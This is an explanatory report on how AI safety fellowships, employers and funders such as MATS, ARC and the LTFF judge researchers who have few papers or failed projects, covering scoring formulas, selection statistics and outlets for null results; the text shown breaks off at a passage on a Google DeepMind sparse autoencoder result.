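Technical execution is itself a weighted average of machine learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). Relevance is 1.0 for direct experience in the streams the applicant wants to join, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience.

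Ines and Karl are two invented applicants. Ines has four first-author papers on systems that recommend films. Karl spent two years trying to detect when a language model is lying. His method failed and he has no papers, but he can describe his experiments and share the code.

| | Ines | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills | 4 | 3 |
| Relevance | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Machine learning engineering | 3 | 3 |
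| Software engineering | 2 | 3 |
| Mathematics | 3 | 2 |
| Soft skills | 3 | 3 |
| Composite | 2.60 | 2.93 |

Ines's technical execution score is 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.7, so her composite is 0.50 × 4 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 2.7 + 0.15 × 3, or about 2.60. Karl's technical score is 2.8 and his composite is 2.93. He scores higher because the formula discounts her research by 40%. If her papers had been about lying by language models, her composite would have been 3.40.

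Karl's place depends heavily on his 3 for research skills. If the language model gave him a 2 because he had nothing published, his composite would fall to 2.43, behind Ines's. One point for research skills adds 0.5 to the composite of someone with direct experience, nearly five times as much as one point for software engineering. A formula with no separate term for papers can still penalise a thin publication record if the grader treats papers as the main proof of research skill.

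The difference between composite scores of 2.43 and 2.93 matters. Empirical applicants who reached mentor review averaged 2.46. In MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, 29% of the top fifth of all empirical applicants made at least one stream's ranking, compared with 8% in the next fifth and 3% or less in the rest.

MATS chose its composite weights by judgement. *Are the composite weights right?* then estimated which weights would best predict mentors' rankings of the 480 applicants who had reached the mentors. The weight on research skills rose from 50% to 57% and the weight on mathematics from 7% to 23%, while the weight on machine learning engineering fell from 17.5% to zero. The new weights predicted the rankings only slightly better than the original ones, and the difference could be due to chance. They also reflect what mentors look for in an application, which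 may not be what makes a good fellow.

### How well applications predict mentor evaluations

Mentors score fellows during the programme on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares the average of these scores with information from the fellows' applications, including education, experience and coding test results. For the eighth and ninth cohorts it also uses reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation.

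R-squared is the share of the variation in mentor scores that a statistical model accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The last column shows the equivalent chance that the model would correctly pick the better-rated of two fellows, compared with 50% for a coin toss, assuming scores follow bell curves.

| Cohort | Fellows | R-squared | Picks the better-rated fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7th | 57 | 0.08 | 59% |
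| 8th | 67 | 0.34 | 70% |
| 9th | 55 | 0.26 | 67% |

Even these modest results overstate how well the models predict, because MATS tested each model on the same fellows used to build it. With so few people, a model can fit noise. If the seventh cohort's model used five application features, as the description suggests, random numbers would have given an R-squared of about 0.09, slightly more than the real data did. With nine features for the later cohorts, the usual correction lowers their R-squared values to about 0.23 and 0.12.

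MATS concludes that an application can identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that fine ranking within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". Mentors, projects and luck could all matter more than anything in the application. If so, a slightly better publication score shouldn't decide between two strong applicants.

Mentor evaluations are also an imperfect measure of research ability. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation across the four scores. Mentors who like a fellow's research also tend to give high marks for knowledge and motivation. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that separate reviewers' grades of the fellows' research plans correlated with mentor scores at only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in the three cohorts.

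The noisier a measure is, the less accurately anything can predict it. If mentor scores had a correlation of 0.7 with a fellow's true ability, even a perfect measure of ability would explain only 49% of the variation in those scores. Some of the variation that applications fail to predict may therefore come from mentors' mistakes.

### A coding test that predicts admission but not performance

MATS's strongest recommendation is to drop its coding test or give it less weight. Applicants to the seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts took the same test, made by CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their results with admission decisions and mentor scores.

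The AUC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant who passed mentors' bar had a higher test score than a randomly chosen applicant who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 means the test is useless for predicting admission, and 1 means it predicts admission perfectly.

| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentor scores | Fellows with mentor scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7th | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
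| 8th | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9th | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

Applicants with high scores were more likely to get in, partly because reviewers could see the scores. But mentors rated fellows with high scores no better than other fellows.

The test may still measure something useful, because MATS has mentor scores only for people it admitted. This problem, called range restriction, makes almost any selection method look worse than it is.

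Suppose half of all applicants are good at research and half are good at coding, with no link between the two skills. Mentors give 2 points for research skill and 1 for coding skill. Among all applicants, good coders would average 2 points, since half would score 3 and half would score 1, while poor coders would average 1.

Now suppose the fellowship rejects everyone who has neither skill. The good coders it admits still average 2, and so do the poor coders, because the only poor coders it admits are good at research. Coding skill is therefore uncorrelated with mentor scores among fellows, even though it adds a full point to a fellow's score.

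Selection also weakens correlations by leaving people whose scores are too similar. If *r* is the correlation among all applicants and *u* is the spread of scores among those admitted, as a fraction of the spread among all applicants, then the correlation among those admitted is

*r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

A true correlation of 0.4 would make the test very useful. But if a programme admits the top 10% by test score alone, the spread of scores among fellows is about 41% of the spread among applicants, and the correlation among fellows falls to 0.18.

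This narrowing can't fully explain the MATS results. The correlation averaged over the three cohorts is about −0.09, with a 95% range of roughly −0.23 to 0.06, so 0.18 would be surprising. But MATS also selected on things other than the test, so fellows with low coding scores probably had other strengths that got them in. As in the two-skill example, this could push the correlation down to zero or below.

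MATS treats the agreement between three cohorts as strong evidence. The agreement makes a fluke less likely, but it can't remove a bias that all three cohorts share. The test may be useless, or it may have already screened out the applicants who would have done poorly. To find out which, MATS would have to admit some people regardless of their test scores and see how they did.

Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run a stream that sets a five-hour research engineering test, which 87 applicants completed. In *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, MATS found almost no correlation (0.05) between these applicants' composite scores and their test results, but warned that all 87 had already passed several rounds of selection.

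The effect can be large. The composite's AUC for predicting mentors' rankings was 0.82 when MATS included all empirical applicants, but 0.68 among those who had reached mentor review. The first figure is higher partly because mentors couldn't normally rank people they never saw, but the second leaves out everyone the composite had rejected.

Range restriction applies to publications too. Someone who gets into MATS without papers probably has an unusual strength elsewhere. Even if fellows with and without papers got the same mentor scores, papers could still be informative about applicants in general.

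MATS says empirical applicants for the cohort starting in January 2027 may still have to take a three-to-five-hour coding assessment.

### Why MATS wants to keep the publication score

MATS recommends that reviewers keep scoring each applicant's publication record, which it calls the most consistent signal across cohorts. It bases this advice mainly on its own *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, which looks at whether fellows published after joining. Among the application features for the eighth and ninth cohorts, the publication score contributed most to the prediction.

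MATS calls this unsurprising, because the score is "directly trying to predict the same thing". People who have published before know how to write a paper, and may have co-authors ready or another paper already under review. They are likely to publish again even if they learn nothing from the fellowship.

The result also comes from very few people. The model for the eighth cohort has 21 fellows, 10 of whom had published, and appears to leave out the 75 who stayed for an extension. The ninth cohort has 87 fellows, but only 13 of those in the model had published, because the others had only about six months to do so.

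Evidence that the publication score predicts mentor evaluations would be more convincing. The summary of MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* claims that the score predicts these evaluations, but the analysis it cites concludes that no application feature was a consistently strong predictor across all three cohorts.

Reviewers' four scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation together explained 16% of the variation in mentor evaluations in the eighth cohort and 18% in the ninth. Four random numbers would have explained about 5% and 7%. The scores therefore probably have some predictive value, but we can't tell from these figures how much of it comes from papers.

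If MATS wants more papers, it makes sense to keep the score and choose people who already publish. If it wants better alignment research, later publication is a poor test of whether it chose well. A fellow who shows that a popular way of detecting lies doesn't work, and explains it in an internal memo, would count as a failure, while one who publishes a minor variation on an existing method would count as a success. Judging selection this way would steadily favour people like Ines over people like Karl.

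A better test would compare the publication score with how experienced researchers judge the fellows' work when they can't see the fellows' names or earlier papers. It would still need to include some fellows admitted with low publication scores, to reduce range restriction.

### Ways around a weak score

Some applicants reached mentors despite failing the composite stage. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and MATS mentor, runs a separate selection process, and 23 of Nanda's trainees also went through the central one. According to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, 9 of them passed the composite stage and 14 failed it. Mentors ranked 5 of the 9 and 8 of the 14, almost the same rate. Many of these rankings probably came from Nanda, who had other information about the trainees.

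The numbers are tiny, and a mentor may favour people they have trained. Still, the numbers fit the idea that someone who has watched a person work can notice ability that doesn't show up in a score based on written materials. The tenth cohort finished in August 2026, so MATS could now check how mentors rated the trainees who got in.

MATS also let 14 applicants through because their coding scores were in the top 10%. Mentors ranked 5 of them (36%), compared with 19% of all empirical applicants who reached mentor review. But the 14 also had slightly better composite scores than average, so they aren't clear cases of people the composite had missed.

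A test of research judgement may be more promising for people without papers. An applicant can do well on such a test whether or not their last project worked. About 400 applicants took MATS's "research taste" test. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that the test predicted mentors' rankings with an AUC of 0.63, about as well as the composite did for the same people. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that adding the first part of the test to the composite seemed to improve the prediction a little, though this could be chance. MATS doesn't yet know whether people who do well on the test become better fellows.

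References give an advantage to people who already know someone in the field. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of the rest. In the ninth cohort, mentors also scored fellows with such a referee slightly higher, at 7.65 out of 10 against 7.31 for the others. But MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that having such a referee added no predictive value once the model included the reviewers' four scores.

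Applicants with a referee in academic machine learning were also more likely to be ranked, but fellows who had one got lower mentor scores on average (7.18 against 7.67). This difference may well be due to chance, since there were about 40 fellows in each group and several kinds of referee to compare. Range restriction could also explain it, if applicants without an academic referee had to be stronger in other ways to get in.

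Applicants can also reapply. MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time ones. Most of the gap arose before applications reached mentors. Some returning applicants may have gained experience since their last attempt, and others may have been stronger to begin with.

MATS advises applicants to make their skills visible, and lists blog posts and open-source projects alongside publications as useful evidence. Applicants therefore have a reason to write up failed projects, even if no conference would accept the result.

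### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic tells applicants to its fellowship that they don't need a PhD, machine learning experience or published papers. It says it cares much more about their ability to do research than about credentials, and that it has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity.

Applicants submit a résumé, samples of their work and references, and explain why they are interested in their area. Those who do well go through technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. In the discussion, someone whose project failed can explain what they tried and why it didn't work. Anthropic hasn't published anything like the MATS data, so outsiders can't tell how often people without papers get that far.

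When Anthropic launched its fellowship programme, it planned to take 10 to 15 fellows for six months and wanted each to produce a paper as first or joint first author. Fellows now have four months, and the aim is a public output such as a paper.

The publication rate Anthropic reports for its fellows depends on which fellows it counts. In an advert for its 2026 cohorts, Anthropic said that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) attributes that figure to the first cohort. In its latest announcement, which covers more than 200 fellows since early 2025, Anthropic says that over 65% have published work from the fellowship. Recent fellows have had less time to publish, and a larger programme may take on different projects, so the lower figure doesn't show that the programme has become worse.

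Anthropic also says that over 35% of past fellows have joined the company full time. It may have hired them because they had published, or because its staff had watched them work for four months. The figures don't show how many of those hired had published, so it's unclear which explanation is right.

Several features of the programme make papers more likely. Mentors propose the projects and fellows choose among them, so newcomers don't have to find a workable question alone. Fellows also get about $15,000 a month for computing. The work is empirical, so results tend to come quickly.

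The same features make the fellowship a poor fit for some research. Its four months are too short for someone who wants to spend two years on an idea that will probably fail, and its focus on empirical work doesn't suit someone who works mainly on definitions or proofs. Fellows who can choose their project also have the usual incentive to pick a safe one that is likely to produce a paper. The programme admits people with thin records and gives them a good chance of improving them, as long as they do the kind of work that gets published.

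### Papers after the fellowship

Fellowships also use papers as evidence that their programs work. On its home page, MATS advertises more than 215 research publications over four years, more than 17,000 citations and an "organizational h-index" of 59, meaning 59 of its papers have at least 59 citations each. It also reports that 75% of fellows from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. The first three numbers give MATS a reason to prefer fellows and projects that produce papers, regardless of what its mentors think of the research.

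The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that over 60% of participants still considered their publication record an obstacle to an alignment career at the end of the programme. Publication records and funding were the two biggest remaining obstacles. Mentors thought that 77% of the participants they evaluated could produce a paper for a top conference within a year, but that only 41% could get a job offer from an AI safety team. If the mentors were right, many participants could produce such a paper and still not get an offer.

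Publishing also takes longer than the initial fellowship. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* found that only 14% of the ninth cohort had at least one publication about six months after the programme, compared with 94% of the 33 people in a group linked to the sixth cohort, after about two years. An employer who requires a paper from the fellowship would therefore reject most fellows who apply straight afterwards.

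Until a fellow publishes a paper, their best evidence may be a reference from their mentor, which they can get even if their project failed. MATS reports that of the 123 alumni who answered a 2025 survey, 32 credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. The respondents chose to take part and were probably more successful than average.

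## How do alignment employers and funders judge conceptual or failed work?

Employers hiring alignment theorists mostly test candidates' mathematics and then work with them for a few weeks. Funders rely more on track records, references and how well applicants reason about their plans. Neither group usually requires papers, but people with thin records may face a longer trial or need someone to vouch for them. No major funder appears to have published a rule for renewing a grant that produced nothing.

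### When experts disagree about progress

Anyone with a language model can test a claim that a method detects when the model is lying. A conceptual project often has no such experiment, no benchmark and no obvious conference to submit to. Its readers have to decide whether the question was worth asking, and experts often disagree about that.

When the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, advertised for theorists in 2023, a commenter questioned the value of its research. ARC's main public work was a paper on heuristic arguments, which estimate the answer to a mathematical question without proving it. ARC hoped to use them to estimate how likely an AI model is to do something catastrophic, even if the behaviour is too rare to show up in tests. The paper mentioned possible uses in machine learning only briefly, in its last appendix. The commenter, who admitted to not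 having studied the paper closely, wasn't convinced that its open problems were useful or interesting. Someone from ARC replied that this was a reasonable opinion and that ARC hadn't yet explained clearly why the work would be valuable.

Funders have the same disagreements among themselves. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was for years a well-known source of small grants for independent researchers. Zhang (2023), one of its managers, wrote in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* that research which excites one manager can seem useless to another. Sometimes no manager believes in a project on its merits, and they disagree about how much to count the applicant's past useful work or endorsements from people who have done useful work.

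In the same discussion, someone asked about grants for metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy works. A fund manager found the subject interesting but didn't see how anyone could know whether a researcher was making real progress. The questioner replied that funders can use their own philosophical judgement or defer to someone else's, and that the lack of a better method was a major reason to study metaphilosophy.

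### How ARC hires theorists

ARC mainly recruits visiting researchers, usually for ten weeks, and most of its team members started this way. It also hires directly into permanent jobs, but says this route has "significantly higher requirements". Most successful candidates have a strong background in a theoretical subject such as mathematics, physics or computer science. Experience with machine learning experiments helps but isn't required. The hiring page doesn't mention papers.

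In 2023, ARC gave applicants a three-hour take-home test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, a half-hour call and a day of interviews at its office. ARC said it cared about research ability, not timed problem-solving, so it also considered track records. It expected to offer full-time jobs to about half of its visiting researchers, and to hire directly only people with a "legible research track-record".

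A good record therefore lets a theorist skip the trial. Someone with a thin record can still get the job, but has to complete the ten-week trial first, with about an even chance of staying on if the 2023 figure still holds. A student can do this over a summer, but someone with a permanent job might have to resign first.

ARC has also given some credit for ideas that failed. In early 2022 it was working on how to train AI systems to report honestly what they believe. It told applicants that they might already have ideas for solving this problem or for breaking proposed solutions, "even if they don't work". Researchers who have spent months on a problem can tell a clever failed attempt from a careless one much more easily than an employer who has never worked on it.

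### Theory at fellowships

ARC also supervises fellows at MATS. According to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, fellows need mathematical maturity, the background of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university, the ability to communicate well about technical subjects, and an interest in ARC's research agenda. ARC prefers people who can do productive research "in the absence of formal problem statements", but doesn't list papers among its criteria. Some projects involve finding counterexamples to proposed algorithms, so a fellow can succeed by showing that an idea doesn't work.

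Theorists can get a place only if MATS has accepted mentors who work on theory. For its winter 2024–25 programme, MATS asked 12 advisers to rate 87 prospective mentors from 1 to 10. Only one adviser worked on agent foundations. MATS generally accepted mentors who averaged at least 7. To widen the range of research, it also took some who averaged between 5 and 7, partly because it thought its choice of advisers might be biased. In neglected areas, it gave special attention to specialists' ratings.

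These adjustments may have worked, since the track that included agent foundations had 17% of the prospective mentors and 16% of those accepted. That track also covered research on cooperation between AI systems and on how they might learn human values, so we can't tell from these figures how pure theorists did.

### Employers closer to experiments

Timaeus applies singular learning theory to alignment. This branch of statistics covers models, such as neural networks, in which many different internal settings can produce the same behaviour. Its *Research scientist and research engineer roles*, for a hiring round that closed in January 2026, describes a 30-minute technical interview and says good references can "notably strengthen" an application. When Timaeus advertised for three more research scientists that spring, it didn't require in-depth knowledge of the theory, and an applicant from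 another area of mathematics could learn it on the job.

FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, tests programming first. Its research scientist advert lists a 72-minute programming assessment, a short call, two one-hour interviews and a paid work trial of one to two weeks. The trial would let someone whose last project failed show how they work, but a philosopher who doesn't program would probably not reach it.

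FAR.AI's *Research Lead* (2026), an advert for a more senior job, says that publications "are useful but aren't the measure". FAR.AI wants to know whether the research changes what AI companies and governments do. This standard helps a researcher who fixed a serious problem at a company and never published it, but a conceptual researcher may find it even harder to show that a government acted on a definition they proposed than to get a paper accepted. FAR.AI also expects a research lead to write code and run experiments.

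An employer can ignore papers and still hire mostly people who have them. Suppose 900 people apply, 100 of whom have papers. The employer tests everyone without looking at their CVs, and hires 10 people with papers and 8 without. That is 10% of the applicants with papers and 1% of the others, because the abilities that help people publish also helped them pass the test. A commenter on a post by Ávila, a pseudonymous applicant for early-career jobs, similarly believes that many employers in this community give a PhD almost no weight but often hire people who have one.

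Ávila's own experience suggests that papers aren't enough either. Ávila had several co-authored conference papers, a perfect grade average and three research internships, but received no offers from the 14 jobs, fellowships and grants on Ávila's list, which included research grants from the LTFF and Open Philanthropy. Ávila's degree was in neither computer science nor public policy, which may have mattered more than the papers.

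### Why funders rely on references

The LTFF made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff, according to one of the managers in Zhang's discussion. It evaluated more than 1,000 applications between January 2022 and April 2023. If each full-time manager worked 1,900 hours a year, they had less than four hours per application on average. Checking a long argument about the nature of agency can easily take longer than that, while a conversation with someone who already knows the applicant's work takes half an hour.

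*Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) shows how personal these judgements could be. One fund manager recommended a researcher because his ideas seemed promising and because the manager learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked. Researchers at MIRI would assess the quality of his work. Such conversations can reveal good reasoning that a CV doesn't show, but only for applicants who can get them.

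Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund seldom made explicit estimates of a grant's costs and benefits. A comment on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023) gives a rough guess of 5% to 20% of grants. For a conceptual project, most of the numbers in such an estimate would be guesses.

Other funders also ask for references, even when they want risky projects. Foresight Institute's programme for high-risk, high-reward work requests references and starts with an in-house check of whether the proposal fits, according to its *Guidelines and Policies* (2025). FAR.AI goes further and considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. Its *Grantmaking* attributes this to limited capacity to evaluate people and says FAR.AI plans to open public calls.

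### Where independent researchers can apply now

EA Funds closed the LTFF in August 2026, after it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing head wrote that full-time grantmakers do little technical work themselves, and that few develop a deep understanding of any area without years of earlier experience. The outgoing head said this makes it hard for them to become confident in promising ideas that others overlook or consider "low status". A conceptual researcher with an unfashionable idea and no papers will therefore struggle to win their confidence.

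Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, is always open to applications, including from individuals (EA Funds, *Transformative AI Fund*). Grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000. EA Funds calls the fund "tolerant of failure" and expects most grants to achieve little or nothing, with a few large successes making up for the rest. But it especially wants to help people start new organisations, which may not suit someone who just wants a year to think. The fund started with only about $1 million, enough to pay about ten alignment researchers for a year at a former LTFF manager's estimate of about $100,000 each.

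Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is much larger. Its technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees itself, and its *Apply for Funding* says it rarely funds unsolicited proposals outside its open programmes. Those programmes include support for people founding safety organisations or changing careers, but none is a general call for technical research by individuals.

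In 2025, Open Philanthropy invited short expressions of interest and said it wanted the bar for submitting one to be low. Its *TAIS RFP* (2025) listed 21 research areas, marking its favourites with a star and those with a high bar for funding with a dagger. Applicants could see in advance which topics its staff doubted. Someone with an idea outside all 21 areas would first have had to persuade the funder that the topic mattered.

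Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* may be the best fit for people with thin records. Applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a budget, a short CV and any university transcripts. They can list papers on the CV, but the funder doesn't ask for them separately. It accepts that plans may be "unlikely to work out", as long as applicants have thought about them critically and in some detail. The grants pay for activities such as study, internships and career exploration, so a researcher who needs several years for one difficult problem will eventually need other funding.

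### How scoring treats a divisive project

Some LTFF managers also make grants through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. According to its *Our grantmaking process*, the fund favours people with a record of valuable work, especially in the same area, but is also open to newcomers to AI safety who show other signs of promise. One manager investigates each application, writes an assessment and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers can then add scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3.

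Averaging scores can work against projects that experts disagree about. Suppose three fund managers each give a sensible experiment a 3, and the fund supports it. A conceptual project that one manager considers brilliant and the others consider mostly pointless might score 5, 1 and 0. Its average is 2, so the fund rejects it, even though the fund says it is open to work that will probably fail but could be very valuable.

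In 2023, the LTFF was so busy that a single manager evaluated most applications and the fund's chair briefly checked the decision. With the same three managers, the conceptual project would have had about a one in three chance of being assigned to the one who liked it.

Lightcone Commons, a new platform that will distribute part of the LTFF's remaining money, may suit such projects better. According to EA Funds, evaluators rank the projects, and each funder chooses which evaluators to follow and how closely. A funder could therefore fund a conceptual project because one trusted evaluator ranked it highly, even if everyone else ranked it last. Applicants still need at least one evaluator who understands the idea and whom a funder trusts. The platform expects to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round.

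### Renewing a grant that produced nothing

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* explains that a grant eligible for renewal goes through another investigation near its end. The investigator looks mainly at progress since the last grant and the case for another round. For most grants, the investigator also checks in about every six months to discuss progress, difficulties and any open questions from the original decision. Most grantees don't have to write formal reports, but individuals often need to submit a brief one for legal reasons.

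Under this process, a null result can count as progress, for example if the researcher has shown that a promising definition leads to a contradiction. But the process doesn't specify how much this counts, so the decision depends on the investigator.

Timing also makes long-shot projects harder to renew. A new grant typically takes one to three months to investigate and another week or two to approve. In 2024, the median individual grantee then waited 22 days for the money. If a renewal took as long, someone on a six-month grant would have to apply two to four months into it to avoid a gap in income. Coefficient Giving says renewals can be faster, but the investigator may still have to judge a difficult project before anyone could expect a result.

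The LTFF made some grants partly to test the researcher. One manager in Zhang's discussion said the main benefit of funding many new researchers near the funding threshold was the chance that they would turn out to be surprisingly good at alignment research. The manager imagined the fund continuing to pay those whose output justified it. Under this approach, a year without output is a problem because the funder has learned little about the researcher's ability.

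Suppose half of all new applicants are strong researchers, and a year of funding costs 1. A strong researcher's next year is worth 3 to the funder, and a weak one's is worth nothing. As in the earlier example of long-shot projects, one failure lowers the chance that a researcher is strong from 50% to 45%. Another year of that researcher's work is then worth 1.35 on average, which is still more than it costs. But a new applicant's year is worth 1.5 on average, so a funder with money for only one of them would pick the new applicant.

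The funder can judge the researcher more accurately by asking them to explain what went wrong. Suppose 80% of strong researchers could explain convincingly why their idea failed and what they would try next, compared with 30% of weak ones. A convincing explanation would raise the chance that this researcher is strong from 45% to 69%, compared with the newcomer's 50%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why funders should judge the reasoning behind a failed project as well as its result.

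A funder may also want to keep supporting a researcher whose idea has failed. If someone spends a year on a definition and finds that it can't be repaired, funding more work on it would be a mistake, but the researcher may deserve a grant for something else.

ARM Fund says it values grants that teach funders something, and gives the example of Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. The LTFF first funded him when other funders were sceptical of such videos, partly to find out whether they worked, and has kept funding him since. His videos reached hundreds of thousands of people, so the managers could see that the experiment had succeeded. They have no audience figures to help them judge a year spent on definitions.

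### People who changed direction

The clearest cases of abandoned alignment projects are at MIRI, and they left Abram Demski looking for funding and Thomas Kwa looking for collaborators. Other researchers have moved between theoretical approaches. Wilson Wu used to work on compact proofs, which give short mathematical guarantees about what a neural network does, and on uses of singular learning theory. According to a MATS biography, Wu now works at ARC on a different way of explaining neural networks and mentors fellows there. The biography gives no reason for the move and doesn't mention whether the earlier projects failed, but a theorist's mathematical skills can remain useful after they leave an agenda.

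Coefficient Giving gave Bryce Cai a grant to spend three to six months moving into technical alignment, and he planned to work through introductory projects on subjects such as interpretability. Before getting far, he got an internship at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and dropped the plan with the funder's support. There he built a test of how well AI agents can design proteins with biology software, and SecureBio hired him full time. The funder now presents the grant as a success, which suggests it doesn't hold grantees to their original plans if they find something better.

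We can't use these cases to estimate how often people recover from a failed agenda. Funders choose which grantees to write about, and fellowships publish biographies of people who became mentors. Someone who didn't get a renewal and went back to an ordinary software job is unlikely to appear on either kind of page.

### Does selection lose conceptual thinkers?

Some people in the field argue that alignment organisations select good programmers and people whom insiders already know, and so miss those who could find better questions. Someone who can notice that everyone has misunderstood a problem may not be able to run experiments quickly, and an employer who starts with a coding test may never meet them. References can make this worse, because people who work on popular approaches are more likely to know the funders and may recommend others who think as they do.

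Organisations can reasonably reply that they should test coding if the job requires it. ARC doesn't require experimental experience for its theory jobs. References are also useful evidence rather than just favouritism, because someone who has argued with a researcher for months about a definition can judge the work better than a stranger who reads it for an hour. But references don't help a person who has worked alone. It also matters who the referees and advisers are. When MATS first described how it chose mentors, a commenter objected that the summary statistics about its anonymous advisers gave outsiders too little information to check the process. MATS had promised the advisers anonymity so that they would be frank, but later named 10 of the 12 with their permission.

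Others defend the demand for work that outsiders can evaluate. They argue that without it, nobody, including the researchers themselves, can tell whether they are slowly becoming less confused or making no progress. Kwa's team at MIRI might have found its mistakes sooner if it had written up its ideas for outsiders. Funders also have to turn down other applicants to pay for each renewal, so they need a better reason than the researcher's own feeling of progress.

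The best answer is that legible work can be worthless too. The commenter who criticised ARC's paper pointed out that hardly anyone cares about most of the countless unproven mathematical statements. A researcher who has to show something every six months can always pick one of those. Work on the harder question of what an AI system's "beliefs" are might produce nothing clear for two years, and a demand for regular results would push people away from it.

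The less time an evaluator can spend with a researcher, the more legible output they need. A funder with less than four hours per application needs something in writing, though a clear account of a failed idea could be enough. An employer who works with someone for ten weeks can judge their thinking directly and needs papers less. The complaint about insiders therefore seems strongest against funders who consider only people with a nomination, because an unknown researcher can't get them to read their written work.

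Nobody appears to have measured how many good conceptual researchers this selection misses. A funder could find out by giving a few grants at random to applicants its reviewers disagreed about, and later comparing their work with that of applicants all the reviewers liked.

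## What can a researcher show in place of papers?

A researcher without papers can show a write-up of what failed, a plan written before the result was known, a log, code, or a reference from someone who watched the work. They can also take a work test or answer questions about the project. Personnel research supports hiring methods in which employers see candidates do or explain the job, though none of these methods predicts performance very well. For a failed project, the best evidence is probably a short account of the failure, backed by someone who saw the work, because AI can now write a convincing account of work that nobody did.

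### Writing up a null result

A good write-up lets an evaluator see how a researcher thinks, including whether they chose a question worth asking and whether they understand why the idea failed. Writing one takes days or weeks if the researcher kept notes, and far longer if they have to reconstruct what they did.

The main danger in presenting a failed experiment is that it proves less than a successful one. One success shows that a method can work, but a failure may just be due to a bug or too little computing time. An evaluator who can't tell whether the idea or the execution was at fault learns little about the researcher.

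The workshop series I Can't Believe It's Not Better, known as ICBINB, deals with this by asking authors to investigate the failure. In 2020 its organisers preferred an explanation but would accept a paper without one if it showed why the result mattered. For the April 2026 meeting at ICLR, which was about large language models, ICBINB asked for four things:

1. The problem, with a precise statement of what would count as an improvement.
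2. A solution from earlier research, and the conditions under which it should work.
3. What happened instead, with numbers and details of the data and computing used.
4. An investigation of why the solution failed, ending with lessons for others.

Papers could be up to four pages long. Authors could also submit a "tiny paper" of up to two pages, which didn't need all four parts. The organisers welcomed first-time authors and gave an award for the most surprising negative result.

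### Where null results and replications can appear

The editors of the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) ask in their *Acceptance Criteria* whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested. They tell reviewers not to reject a paper because its method isn't novel or doesn't beat the best existing result. A careful null result can meet these criteria, but a class report that reruns a published experiment without finding anything of wider use probably can't.

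According to TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, papers the journal rejects stay online, though without the authors' names unless they choose to reveal them. NeurIPS authors don't face this drawback.

TMLR is also the way into the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 as an exercise in reproducing published results. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* confirms that the challenge is now an official track, new for the 2026 conference. Authors must first get their paper into TMLR, and the organisers then check that it fits the track. The paper has to test claims published at a leading conference or journal since 2025. In NeurIPS's announcement, *MLRC 2026*, the organisers promise to value failures to reproduce a result as much as confirmations.

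The papers appear only at the Sydney site of the conference, from 6 to 13 December, and are not part of the NeurIPS proceedings. A CV that lists one as just "NeurIPS 2026" would therefore mislead an employer who counts main-track papers. The same label would be misleading for the 64 TMLR papers that NeurIPS placed in its separate journal track this year.

Researchers who work on language can also submit to the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP, which takes papers of up to four pages. This year it invited authors to name the work that reported the original positive result, so that both sides could discuss it. BlackboxNLP runs a challenge to test how well published findings hold up, for example against very simple baselines.

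These outlets suit experiments better than theory, as Gross and Bergstrom expected of journals that accept null results. TMLR does accept new frameworks for the theory of learning, so some mathematical work could fit there, but a forum post is a more realistic outlet for most failed conceptual research.

### A negative result from Google DeepMind

One of the best-known null results in alignment never became a paper. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted a set of research notes that they didn't think would fit together as a paper. The notes were about sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many parts in the hope that each matches a concept people can recognise. The team and much of the field had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders.

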